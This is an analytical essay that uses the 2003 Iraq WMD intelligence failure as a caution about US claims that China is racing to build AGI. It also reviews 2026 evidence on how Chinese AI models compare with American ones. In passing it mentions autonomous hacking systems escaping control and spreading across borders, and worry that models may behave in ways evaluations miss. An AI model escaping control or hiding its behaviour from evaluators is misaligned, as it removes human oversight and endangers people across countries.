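# The Iraq weapons failure as a warning about US claims on Chinese AI

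## How US intelligence got Iraq's weapons wrong

In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. Their main public justification was the claim that Saddam Hussein's government held chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found neither the weapons nor the programme. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out why. It reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments. Some commentators now cite the episode as a warning against American claims that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people).

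Much of the argument about Iraq concerns threat inflation, which is presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports, either deliberately or by honest mistake. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, illustrates it with a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire who hears about avalanche deaths in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may all be true but still give the skier a false idea of the risk. An older American example is the missile gap, the false belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

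Analysts also need separate evidence for what a rival is able to do and what it has decided to do. On Iraq, they repeatedly treated evidence of capability as if it settled the question of intention.

### The surprise of 1991

The agencies' first error was to underestimate Iraq's weapons programmes. In November 1990, shortly before the Gulf War, they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. After the war they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium for a bomb and had come much closer to building one than almost anyone had expected. Analysts had also underestimated the biological programme. They had thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of agent, but in declarations that began in 1995, Iraq admitted to making 30,165 litres.

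According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, this discovery shaped how analysts read the country. Still, they stayed cautious for years. UN inspectors left in 1998, after Saddam stopped them from working, yet in December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps towards a new nuclear programme. By 2002 analysts had begun to worry that they might "again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". It is hard to prove that this worry made them overcorrect, but when they explained away contrary evidence, they usually pointed to how well Iraq had hidden things before.

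### The October 2002 Estimate

In September 2002, with Congress already debating military action, members of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. An Estimate is a formal joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies and normally takes several months, but the agencies had three weeks. They had never written an Estimate devoted to these programmes, and their last in-depth joint assessment of them dated from December 2000, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 inquiry.

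The National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The agencies put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons and said Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological agents. They judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was likely to have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. They also wrote, "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs."

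Analysts had little evidence for their estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, which they based largely on gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old stocks and on its capacity to make more. Their claim that Iraq had added much of the stockpile in the past year came from satellite pictures of activity at ammunition depots. The United States had started photographing those depots more often, and analysts who did not know this may have mistaken more pictures for more activity. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq had little chemical programme left. They reversed course after reports of mobile biological laboratories, reasoning that a government hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The commission calls this "layering", in which analysts build one judgment on another without carrying forward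 the doubts about the first.

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the agencies learned about in 2001. The CIA believed Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

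Energy was right, and the evidence was available at the time. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, nevertheless advised that the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, which Energy had published in August 2001. The Senate committee called the centre's work a "serious lapse".

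Other evidence also suggested that the tubes were not meant for centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that rotors of this size could enrich uranium, but so inefficiently that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make enough for one bomb a year. The agencies cited the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the purchase was important, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 a tube for a version with less exacting specifications. When a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency declined, having already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

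All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency treated this as proof that Iraq intended to use them in one. The Estimate reported that "most agencies" believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but readers could not easily tell that the agencies had incompatible reasons. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. Those reports rested on forged documents. The department's own analyst later conceded that it had not wanted to deny, on the eve of war, that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the conclusion outright.

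### Curveball

The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom the agencies codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him, refused to let Americans question him, and passed his statements to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency's human intelligence branch considered itself only a conduit and did not try to vet him. The Estimate attributed the claim to several sources. Of the other three, one had supplied a report that the CIA already considered a fabrication, and another later recanted.

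Warnings about Curveball accumulated. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile trailers used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. A CIA division chief recalled that in the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign intelligence service told him over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be inventing things. That December, a CIA officer argued in a heated meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball, but an analyst who found his reports detailed and technically sound won the argument.

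Secretary of State Colin Powell heard none of these doubts before he described the laboratories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Accounts differ on whether the doubts reached the CIA's leaders. One officer described warning the agency's director, George Tenet, by telephone and getting the reply "yeah, yeah". The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that Tenet and his deputy said they recalled no such warnings. The CIA did not question Curveball directly until March 2004, and it withdrew his reports two months later.

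### How the caveats disappeared

Readers of the classified Estimate could see the dissents, but the public got a separate paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The White House had commissioned it in May 2002, before anyone requested an Estimate. When officials later tried to make the two documents match, the public paper lost phrases such as "we assess". In the classified version, the agencies judged that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts and admitted that they lacked specific information. The public paper left out that admission and stated as fact that Baghdad "hides large portions" of those efforts.

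Senior officials then went beyond both documents. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Intelligence Bell Curve* (2003) lists phrases they used in public, including "absolute certainty" and "leaves no doubt". The gap between their statements and the intelligence was especially wide on terrorism. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed out, the Senate committee found that the CIA had seen no formal relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda and no evidence that Iraq had helped with al-Qaeda's attacks, and that these assessments had circulated widely within the executive branch. In July 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Congress that the coalition had acted because it saw the evidence "in a dramatic new light" after the attacks of 11 September 2001, not because it had dramatic new evidence.

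### Why Iraq looked guilty

The Iraq Survey Group, which carried out the main search after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had destroyed its biological weapons soon after the Gulf War. It found no substantial chemical stockpile and no mobile biological laboratories. Two captured trailers had almost certainly been built to generate hydrogen. The agencies had been right that Iraq's missiles exceeded the UN range limit. They were also partly right about Saddam's wishes, since the group found signs that he hoped to return to nuclear work once sanctions ended, although this hope fell short of a decision to build a weapon.

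The UN had tied the lifting of sanctions to disarmament, and Saddam at first tried to conceal the weapons he had. When inspections proved more intrusive than he expected, he ordered the secret destruction of undeclared weapons in 1991. Iraq kept no proper record, so it could not prove later that the weapons were gone. Saddam was also reluctant to make their absence clear, because he feared Iran and wanted it to believe that he could still use them. Only a handful of officials knew the weapons were gone. When he told his senior officers in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, they were surprised, and many commanders evidently went on believing that some remained.

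The commission accepts that suspicion was therefore reasonable, but criticizes the agencies for letting it become a presumption that no evidence could change. Iraq said, truthfully, that the tubes were for rockets, and analysts called this a cover story. UN inspectors had looked for mobile laboratories for years without finding any, which the CIA took, in a memorandum, to "indicate they are well hidden". Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, and intelligence officers tended to treat such reports as disinformation. In twelve years, the agencies produced no analysis of the possibility that Saddam had disarmed.

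### The dispute over the cause

Both official inquiries blamed the errors mainly on the agencies. The Senate committee concluded that most of the Estimate's major judgments overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it. The WMD Commission blamed poor collection, bad analysis and a failure to tell policymakers how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. It found no analyst who had changed a judgment under political pressure, though it described a climate in which some analysts felt dissent would be unwelcome. But the commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, as Silberman acknowledged in The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*.

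The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that the same managers and methods had produced more cautious and more accurate estimates until 2002. Its earlier *Intelligence Failures* (2004) pointed to Vice President Dick Cheney's repeated visits to the CIA and concluded that the shift in the estimates "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. Writers attribute to Cheney the "one percent doctrine" of treating a 1% chance of catastrophe as a certainty when deciding how to respond. The chronology somewhat weakens Carnegie's objection, because analysts began changing their biological judgment in response to Curveball's reports in 2000 and their nuclear judgment in response to the tubes in 2001, before the public campaign for war.

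The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, places the failure in politics. He recognises threat inflation by any of four signs:

- claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
- worst-case assertions on many unrelated questions at once;
- a double standard in weighing evidence that favours the worst case;
- circular logic, as when Saddam's hostility proved the weapons and the weapons proved his hostility.

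Kaufmann finds all four in the case for war, and he gives five reasons why public debate did not correct them. Officials recast Saddam from a regional aggressor whom the United States could contain into a source of terrorist attacks on Americans. They also controlled which intelligence the public saw, and the presidency's authority on foreign policy gave them an advantage over better-informed critics. The press, independent experts and the opposition failed to check the officials. Finally, the shock of the September 2001 attacks had reduced scepticism. Only this last reason was specific to the time, so Kaufmann thinks such failures could recur.

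His claim that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies is hard to maintain after the tubes and Curveball. It is easier to defend on the question of Saddam's intentions. In the Estimate, the agencies judged that Saddam was holding back from attacking the United States for the time being because he feared giving it a stronger cause for war. They had low confidence in any judgment about whether he would share weapons with al-Qaeda. The argument for invading at once depended on Saddam being impossible to deter, and the agencies had not concluded that he was.

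Robert Jervis, also a political scientist, starts with the agencies' reasoning in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011). According to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, the Hudson Institute's review of the book, he faults the Estimate more for its certainty than for its content. In his view, the agencies' reading of Saddam was "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives", and he doubts that harder questioning would have changed it substantially. The WMD Commission similarly concedes that analysts would probably not have reached the right answer even if they had seriously considered that Iraq might have disarmed. Critics at Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, reply that intelligence errors cannot explain the invasion, since the campaign to sell it began before the agencies wrote the Estimate. That is a fair point about the decision for war, but it does not refute Jervis's explanation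 of the agencies' mistake.

The two diagnoses call for different precautions. If Kaufmann is right, legislators, journalists and outside experts can guard against a similar failure, provided they can see the dissents and grow suspicious when officials interpret every uncertainty as a sign of danger. Jervis is less reassuring, because he argues that even honest analysts under no pressure would have believed Iraq had the weapons. But they could have said how thin the evidence was, and policymakers could then have asked what would follow if the most plausible reading was wrong.

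## Who compares the AI race with Iraq, and which claims they attack

Critics who invoke past intelligence failures are usually attacking the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are in a contest for advanced AI that one of them will decisively win. Some advocates of this narrative say China is already racing to build AGI, while others say only that it will start once its leaders grasp what AGI could do. The Iraq comparison works better against confident claims about what China is doing now than against forecasts.

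### Aschenbrenner's argument

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. Dubach (2026) explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner counts tenfold increases in "effective compute", which combines the computing power behind AI models with improvements in their algorithms. He extends this trend to conclude that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. AGI would then speed up AI research and, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, lead about a year later to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human across almost all cognitive work.

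In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War, rather than the Iraq weapons failure, to show what a technological lead can do. The American-led coalition, with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He imagines billions of automated scientists completing a century of military development in less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead, and would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

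In 2024 he wrote that American companies had a clear lead because they had bet far more on AI. But he thought China could catch up by making good enough chips at home, building power plants faster than the United States and stealing algorithms or entire models from poorly guarded American laboratories. He also thought a close race would be dangerous in itself, because the United States could pause to fix safety problems if it led by two years but not if it led by two months.

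The last step is a government project. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and joint ventures with the AI companies. This is mainly a prediction, but he also calls such a project the only sane option.

The argument depends heavily on what China's leaders will decide, but Aschenbrenner acknowledges, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (Chinese Communist Party). He expects an extraordinary Chinese effort "if and when" the party "wakes up to AGI", and he wants the United States to assume it will face one.

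### The USCC proposal

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a programme much like the one Aschenbrenner had predicted. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. In the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, released on 19 November 2024, the commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

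Under the USCC proposal, Congress would give the executive branch money and multi-year authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give AI equipment a "DX Rating", which puts the government's most urgent orders ahead of a supplier's other work. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese "extremely seriously". Helberg's statement resembles the pre-war claims about Iraq more than any other in this debate, because he asserted as fact what a rival government was doing. The commission's report was more measured about the two countries' relative strength. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commissioners called the countries "neck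 and neck" in emerging technologies, with the leader varying by technology. That judgment concerns capability across many fields and does not show that China had decided to build AGI.

Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, gave a different reason for it. In an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he recalled telling them to assume that China's progress could surprise the United States at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. When the interviewer raised the danger of humans losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese.

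Kuiken has a point about surprises. The intelligence agencies learned in 1991 that they had underestimated Iraq's weapons programs, but fear of another surprise may have contributed to their overestimate in 2002. His reasoning also makes the case for racing very hard to disprove, because a lack of warning signs will not reassure someone who expects no warning.

### The few writers who name Iraq

Critics of these claims rarely mention Iraq's weapons. The most developed comparison is in the economist Jeffrey Sachs's Project Syndicate column *America's War on Chinese Technology* (7 November 2019), which predates the USCC proposal. The column is about 5G mobile network equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and does not mention AI.

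Sachs argues that American officials were applying the one percent doctrine to Huawei. Nobody could prove its equipment was safe, so the officials treated it as a certain danger and pressed other countries to ban it. They produced no evidence of a "backdoor" through which China could spy, and Britain had found none. Sachs thinks governments should consider the probabilities on both sides of a decision. In 2003, he writes, that would have meant weighing a supposed 1% risk that terrorists would obtain Iraqi weapons against a 99% risk of fighting a war on a false premise.

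Sachs describes similar reasoning in both cases, but the actions differ. Barring Huawei may make a country's network more expensive and slower to build, but unlike the invasion of Iraq, it can be reversed. American officials also pointed out that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state on national security. If that is the worry, an inspection that finds no backdoor offers only limited assurance about the future. Sachs answers that countries could almost surely close a backdoor if they found one later.

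In 2023 William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, called advocates of higher Pentagon spending "masters of threat inflation" about China. He was attacking the Replicator Initiative, a Pentagon plan to build large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, and he does not discuss AGI. He says the Pentagon exaggerated the strength of Iraq and other regional powers after the Cold War to protect its budget, and he describes the Iraq war as ruinously expensive. He does not use the false intelligence of 2002 in his argument.

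The journalist Robert Wright (2026), in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, criticises the American foreign policy establishment for wars of regime change and for its thinking about AI. He argues that its members treat AI as a contest with one winner, when the United States and China could both lose, for instance if autonomous hacking systems escaped control and spread across borders. In an interview for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he argued that framing AI as a race defeats its own purpose. He too leaves out Iraq's weapons. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has also looked to the 2003 invasion for lessons about AI policy.

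Few writers explicitly compare Iraq's missing weapons with a Chinese race to AGI. Those who doubt the race narrative far more often use older examples to make a similar point.

### The missile gap and the German bomb

The journalist Garrison Lovely answered Helberg in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day as the USCC's report. He looked through all 793 pages of the report for evidence that China was racing to AGI and found none. The commissioners mentioned AGI only a few times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely asked Helberg for comment and got no reply.

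Lovely asks why the commissioners did not publish solid evidence that China is racing, if they had it. He does not claim to know that China isn't. He also distinguishes between wanting to lead the world in AI, which China's government has long said is its goal, and trying to build AGI. A country could pursue the first through ordinary industrial growth without attempting the second.

One possible answer to his question is that the evidence is classified. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission received classified briefings, and it can put what it learns from them in a classified annex. The commissioners named some of the subjects, such as Taiwan's priorities and China's overhead surveillance. AGI was not among them, but the commissioners did not give a complete list. The public therefore cannot tell whether Helberg had secret evidence or none.

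Lovely found other reasons to doubt the commission's expertise. Its report refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, a "closed model". A more serious problem is that the commissioners defined AGI in two ways in the same sentence, as AI that is "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and as AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The first describes AGI, but the second is close to superintelligence, so it is unclear what the programme would have to achieve.

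Lovely's article on Obsolete uses the missile gap as a historical parallel. Warnings about the gap helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four long-range missiles while the United States had dozens. The week before the USCC report, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, warned in Washington of a "compute gap", which Lovely saw as an echo of the missile gap. *Do we have an AI gap* also compares the missile gap with Senator Dave McCormick's concerns about Chinese dominance in AI.

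Haydn Belfield, a researcher on the risks of advanced technology, had already made this comparison in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, an article he co-wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The article pairs the missile gap with the wartime race for the atomic bomb. Most of the scientists who urged the United States to build the bomb feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. But in June 1942, Hitler decided against a crash programme. His advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the labour and materials for other weapons. The Americans did not know this and pressed on, so nuclear weapons arrived sooner than they otherwise would have.

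This history is awkward for the USCC, because the race it chose as a model was against a rival that had dropped out. But Belfield and his co-author accept that the scientists were right to act on what they knew in 1942. They criticize the poor intelligence and recommend gathering more information on both capabilities and intentions. They call China's government a real threat and advise policymakers against both complacency and panic.

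They also warn that AI may be especially easy to misjudge. Drawing on work by the AI expert Missy Cummings, they point out that a country can fake a software advance fairly easily, and its rivals may then spend heavily trying to match something that does not exist.

### Why Iraq is a useful addition

In some ways the missile gap is a better match for AI than Iraq is. It involved a powerful rival and a contest to build something, whereas Iraq was a weak state that the United States could invade. It also shared some of the features that made the Iraq case notorious. Officials sidelined the Army and the Navy, which disputed the gap, and the government kept the true state of the Soviet force secret for years.

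Iraq offers a much fuller record of how secrecy can mislead the public. Investigators could compare the classified Estimate with the version the CIA published and see which doubts had been left out. If Helberg based his statement on classified briefings, the public cannot know what caveats came with them.

Some intelligence specialists disagreed with the claims about Iraq's weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*, the State Department's intelligence bureau refused to predict when Iraq might have a nuclear weapon because it could not set a timetable for "activities it does not now see happening". Its dissent had little effect on the public case for war. In Britain, Brian Jones, the chief specialist on weapons of mass destruction in the Defence Intelligence Staff, tried to moderate the government's claims and mostly failed, according to the Federation of American Scientists'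 description of his book. An outsider who hears that officials agree about China's AI plans should therefore ask whether any specialists dissented and on what grounds.

The two episodes also differ in when the truth came out. The new count of Soviet missiles arrived in 1961, after the United States had started building its own but before anyone had fought a war over the mistake. In Iraq, the proof came only after the invasion. A programme to build AGI would fall somewhere between the two. Congress could cancel the funding, but other countries would still know what the programme had discovered and why the United States had started it. China might respond with its own programme. The result would be a provoked race, caused by one side acting on the mistaken belief that a race was already under way.

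### Who gains from the race narrative

Some critics suspect that companies promote the race narrative because they profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the industry's use of the narrative from 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety tests on powerful AI models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website that carried the warning.

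Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, and Palantir, a defence software company, both cited China when calling for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. Helberg has advised Palantir's chief executive. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essays, and Transformer reports that the fund grew to more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

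In 2017, seven years before Helberg said that China was racing, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

A claim can still be true even if the people making it profit from it. People who build AI stand to gain from public alarm about it, but they may also understand it better than most of their critics, and Transformer accepts that some of them are sincere. Commercial interest doesn't favour a single policy either. Anthropic, another leading AI company, wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China so that democracies stay ahead. Nvidia, which designs such chips, opposes the limits and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sceptics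 can also have connections to companies. Sachs disclosed that he had written an unpaid foreword to a Huawei report before he defended the company.

A speaker's interest should affect how far people trust his unsupported assertions. If Altman had given officials documents about a Chinese programme, they could have checked the documents, and his hopes of funding would hardly have mattered. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* takes roughly this approach to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It notes that he profits when people believe AI is powerful, yet it takes his warnings about the technology seriously. It rejects his view of China as a threat to the United States because, in its judgment, he infers the threat from China's repression at home and gives no evidence for the inference.

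Experts with no financial stake can also make this kind of error, as the CIA analysts who misread Iraq's aluminium tubes did.

### The argument in three premises

Put together, the critics' points make an argument that none of them states in quite this form:

1. Confident claims about a rival's hidden programme can be badly wrong when assumptions fill gaps in the evidence.
2. Claims that China is racing to AGI rest on evidence of that kind.
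3. Acting on such a claim, if it is false, would be costly and hard to undo.

The conclusion is that the United States should not start a race programme until its advocates have produced public evidence that China is racing.

Iraq establishes the first premise, which is only that such claims can be wrong. It does not establish the second, because mistakes about Baghdad in 2002 are not evidence of Beijing's plans for AI. The third requires comparing the harm of acting too soon with the harm of waiting. If China really were racing and a short lead proved decisive, a government that waited for public evidence could lose more than one that acted too soon.

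The argument is also stronger against Helberg than against Aschenbrenner. Helberg made a factual claim about China, so it is fair to ask for his evidence. Aschenbrenner has already conceded that he does not know what China's leaders intend, so his critics have to show that preparing for a race that may never come would do more harm than starting late if it does.

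## What the evidence says about China's AI capabilities and intentions

The second premise was that claims about a Chinese race rest on thin evidence, with assumptions filling the gaps. It holds much better for China's intentions than for its capabilities. Anyone can download and test many leading Chinese models, but outsiders have to infer what China's leaders have decided about AGI from their plans, spending and behaviour.

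### How far behind Chinese models are

American models clearly lead the latest ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that scores AI models on a broad set of tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points, and the best models from OpenAI and Google have 62 each. The top Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranks twelfth with 47. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng reported these figures on 6 December 2026 in *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?").

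Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old tests. Qi thinks the new tests are a better guide, because what matters now is whether a model can do difficult work on its own for long periods.

Other measurements from 2026 showed a much smaller gap. *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, claimed a record low of about 3%. These percentages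 come from different tests than the scores of 47 and 65, which are 28% apart, so the larger figure does not mean the American lead grew tenfold in a few months. A test on which all the leading models score near the maximum will show little difference between them.

The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it to be about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months and pointed to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

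American companies also have far more money and computing power. The AI Index put private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion. By comparison, Z.ai, one of China's leading developers, was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to CAISI's (2026) assessment of its GLM-5.2 model. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American laboratories use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese companies build more efficient models and may give up some performance to do so.

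### Testing the models directly

Many of the best Chinese systems are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and test. This is the main difference from Iraq. In 2002, American analysts had no weapon or mobile laboratory to examine, so they inferred their existence from satellite pictures, purchases and an informant they had never met.

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 shows how quickly testers can now check a claim. The model beat the newest American models in one ranking of front-end coding, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* estimated more cautiously that the gap had shrunk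 from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, K3 had to attack a simulated company network, which required 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a second test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. The institutes called their results preliminary and tested only hacking, so the results did not disprove K3's strength in coding, but they did show that "caught up" was too broad a claim.

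Direct testing can also correct a developer's claims. DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to two recent American models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI found V4 closer to the older GPT-5, although it nearly matched the best American models in mathematics.

Readers who distrust an American agency's verdict on Chinese products can look at other tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes a British study in which GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking skills of closed American models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. These groups disagree about the exact gap, but other researchers can check their results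 by running the same models.

Tests of released models show only the minimum that China can do. A company may keep a stronger model for its own use, and the armed forces may have systems that no foreigner has seen. A model's weights do not show how its developer or the government plans to use it. American analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 because they missed what Iraq was hiding, and they could make the same mistake with unreleased Chinese systems.

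### Chinese models in American companies

American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models is further evidence of Chinese capability. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on this use on 20 November 2026. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, drew on hearings, classified briefings and government advisories. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also received briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

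Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimates that replacing one could take six months. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

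These companies could have used American models but chose Chinese ones, partly for their low cost. Their choice shows that the Chinese models are good enough for demanding commercial work, though not that they are the best available. The chairmen themselves describe the performance as "near-frontier", but add that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

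The chairmen also claim that China is deliberately distributing open-weight models, with support from state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on them. They compare this with the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which the American government later paid to remove from the country's networks. Whether or not they are right, this strategy differs from a race to AGI. A government that expected AGI to give one country decisive power would have good reason to keep its best models secret, since publishing them helps its rivals. But China could allow open releases now and stop them later, so its current policy is only modest evidence about its long-term plans.

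The chairmen warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, a concern that public tests cannot settle. They attached an annex on links between Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, and the cyber branch of the Chinese military. Another annex is classified.

### What China's leaders appear to want

China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who challenged Jacob Helberg's claim that China was racing to AGI, argued that these targets implied ordinary industrial growth. One reader objected that a document from 2017 is almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think now. The objection is fair, because the plan came out five years before ChatGPT and most people in the field have changed their expectations since then.

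The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the US intelligence agencies' current public view in March, in its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies call China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI and say it is "driving AI adoption at scale" at home and abroad, using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. A year earlier, they had described a national strategy to make China the "most influential AI power by 2030".

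None of the passages that Defense One quotes mentions AGI. They describe a country spreading AI through its economy and gaining influence by exporting it, which a government could do without believing that AGI is near. The foreword also advises caution about thinking that "every problem in the world directly threatens us". The public paper on Iraq in 2002 was far more certain in tone. But as in 2002, the public cannot see everything the agencies have written, and ODNI offers policymakers further information in a classified setting.

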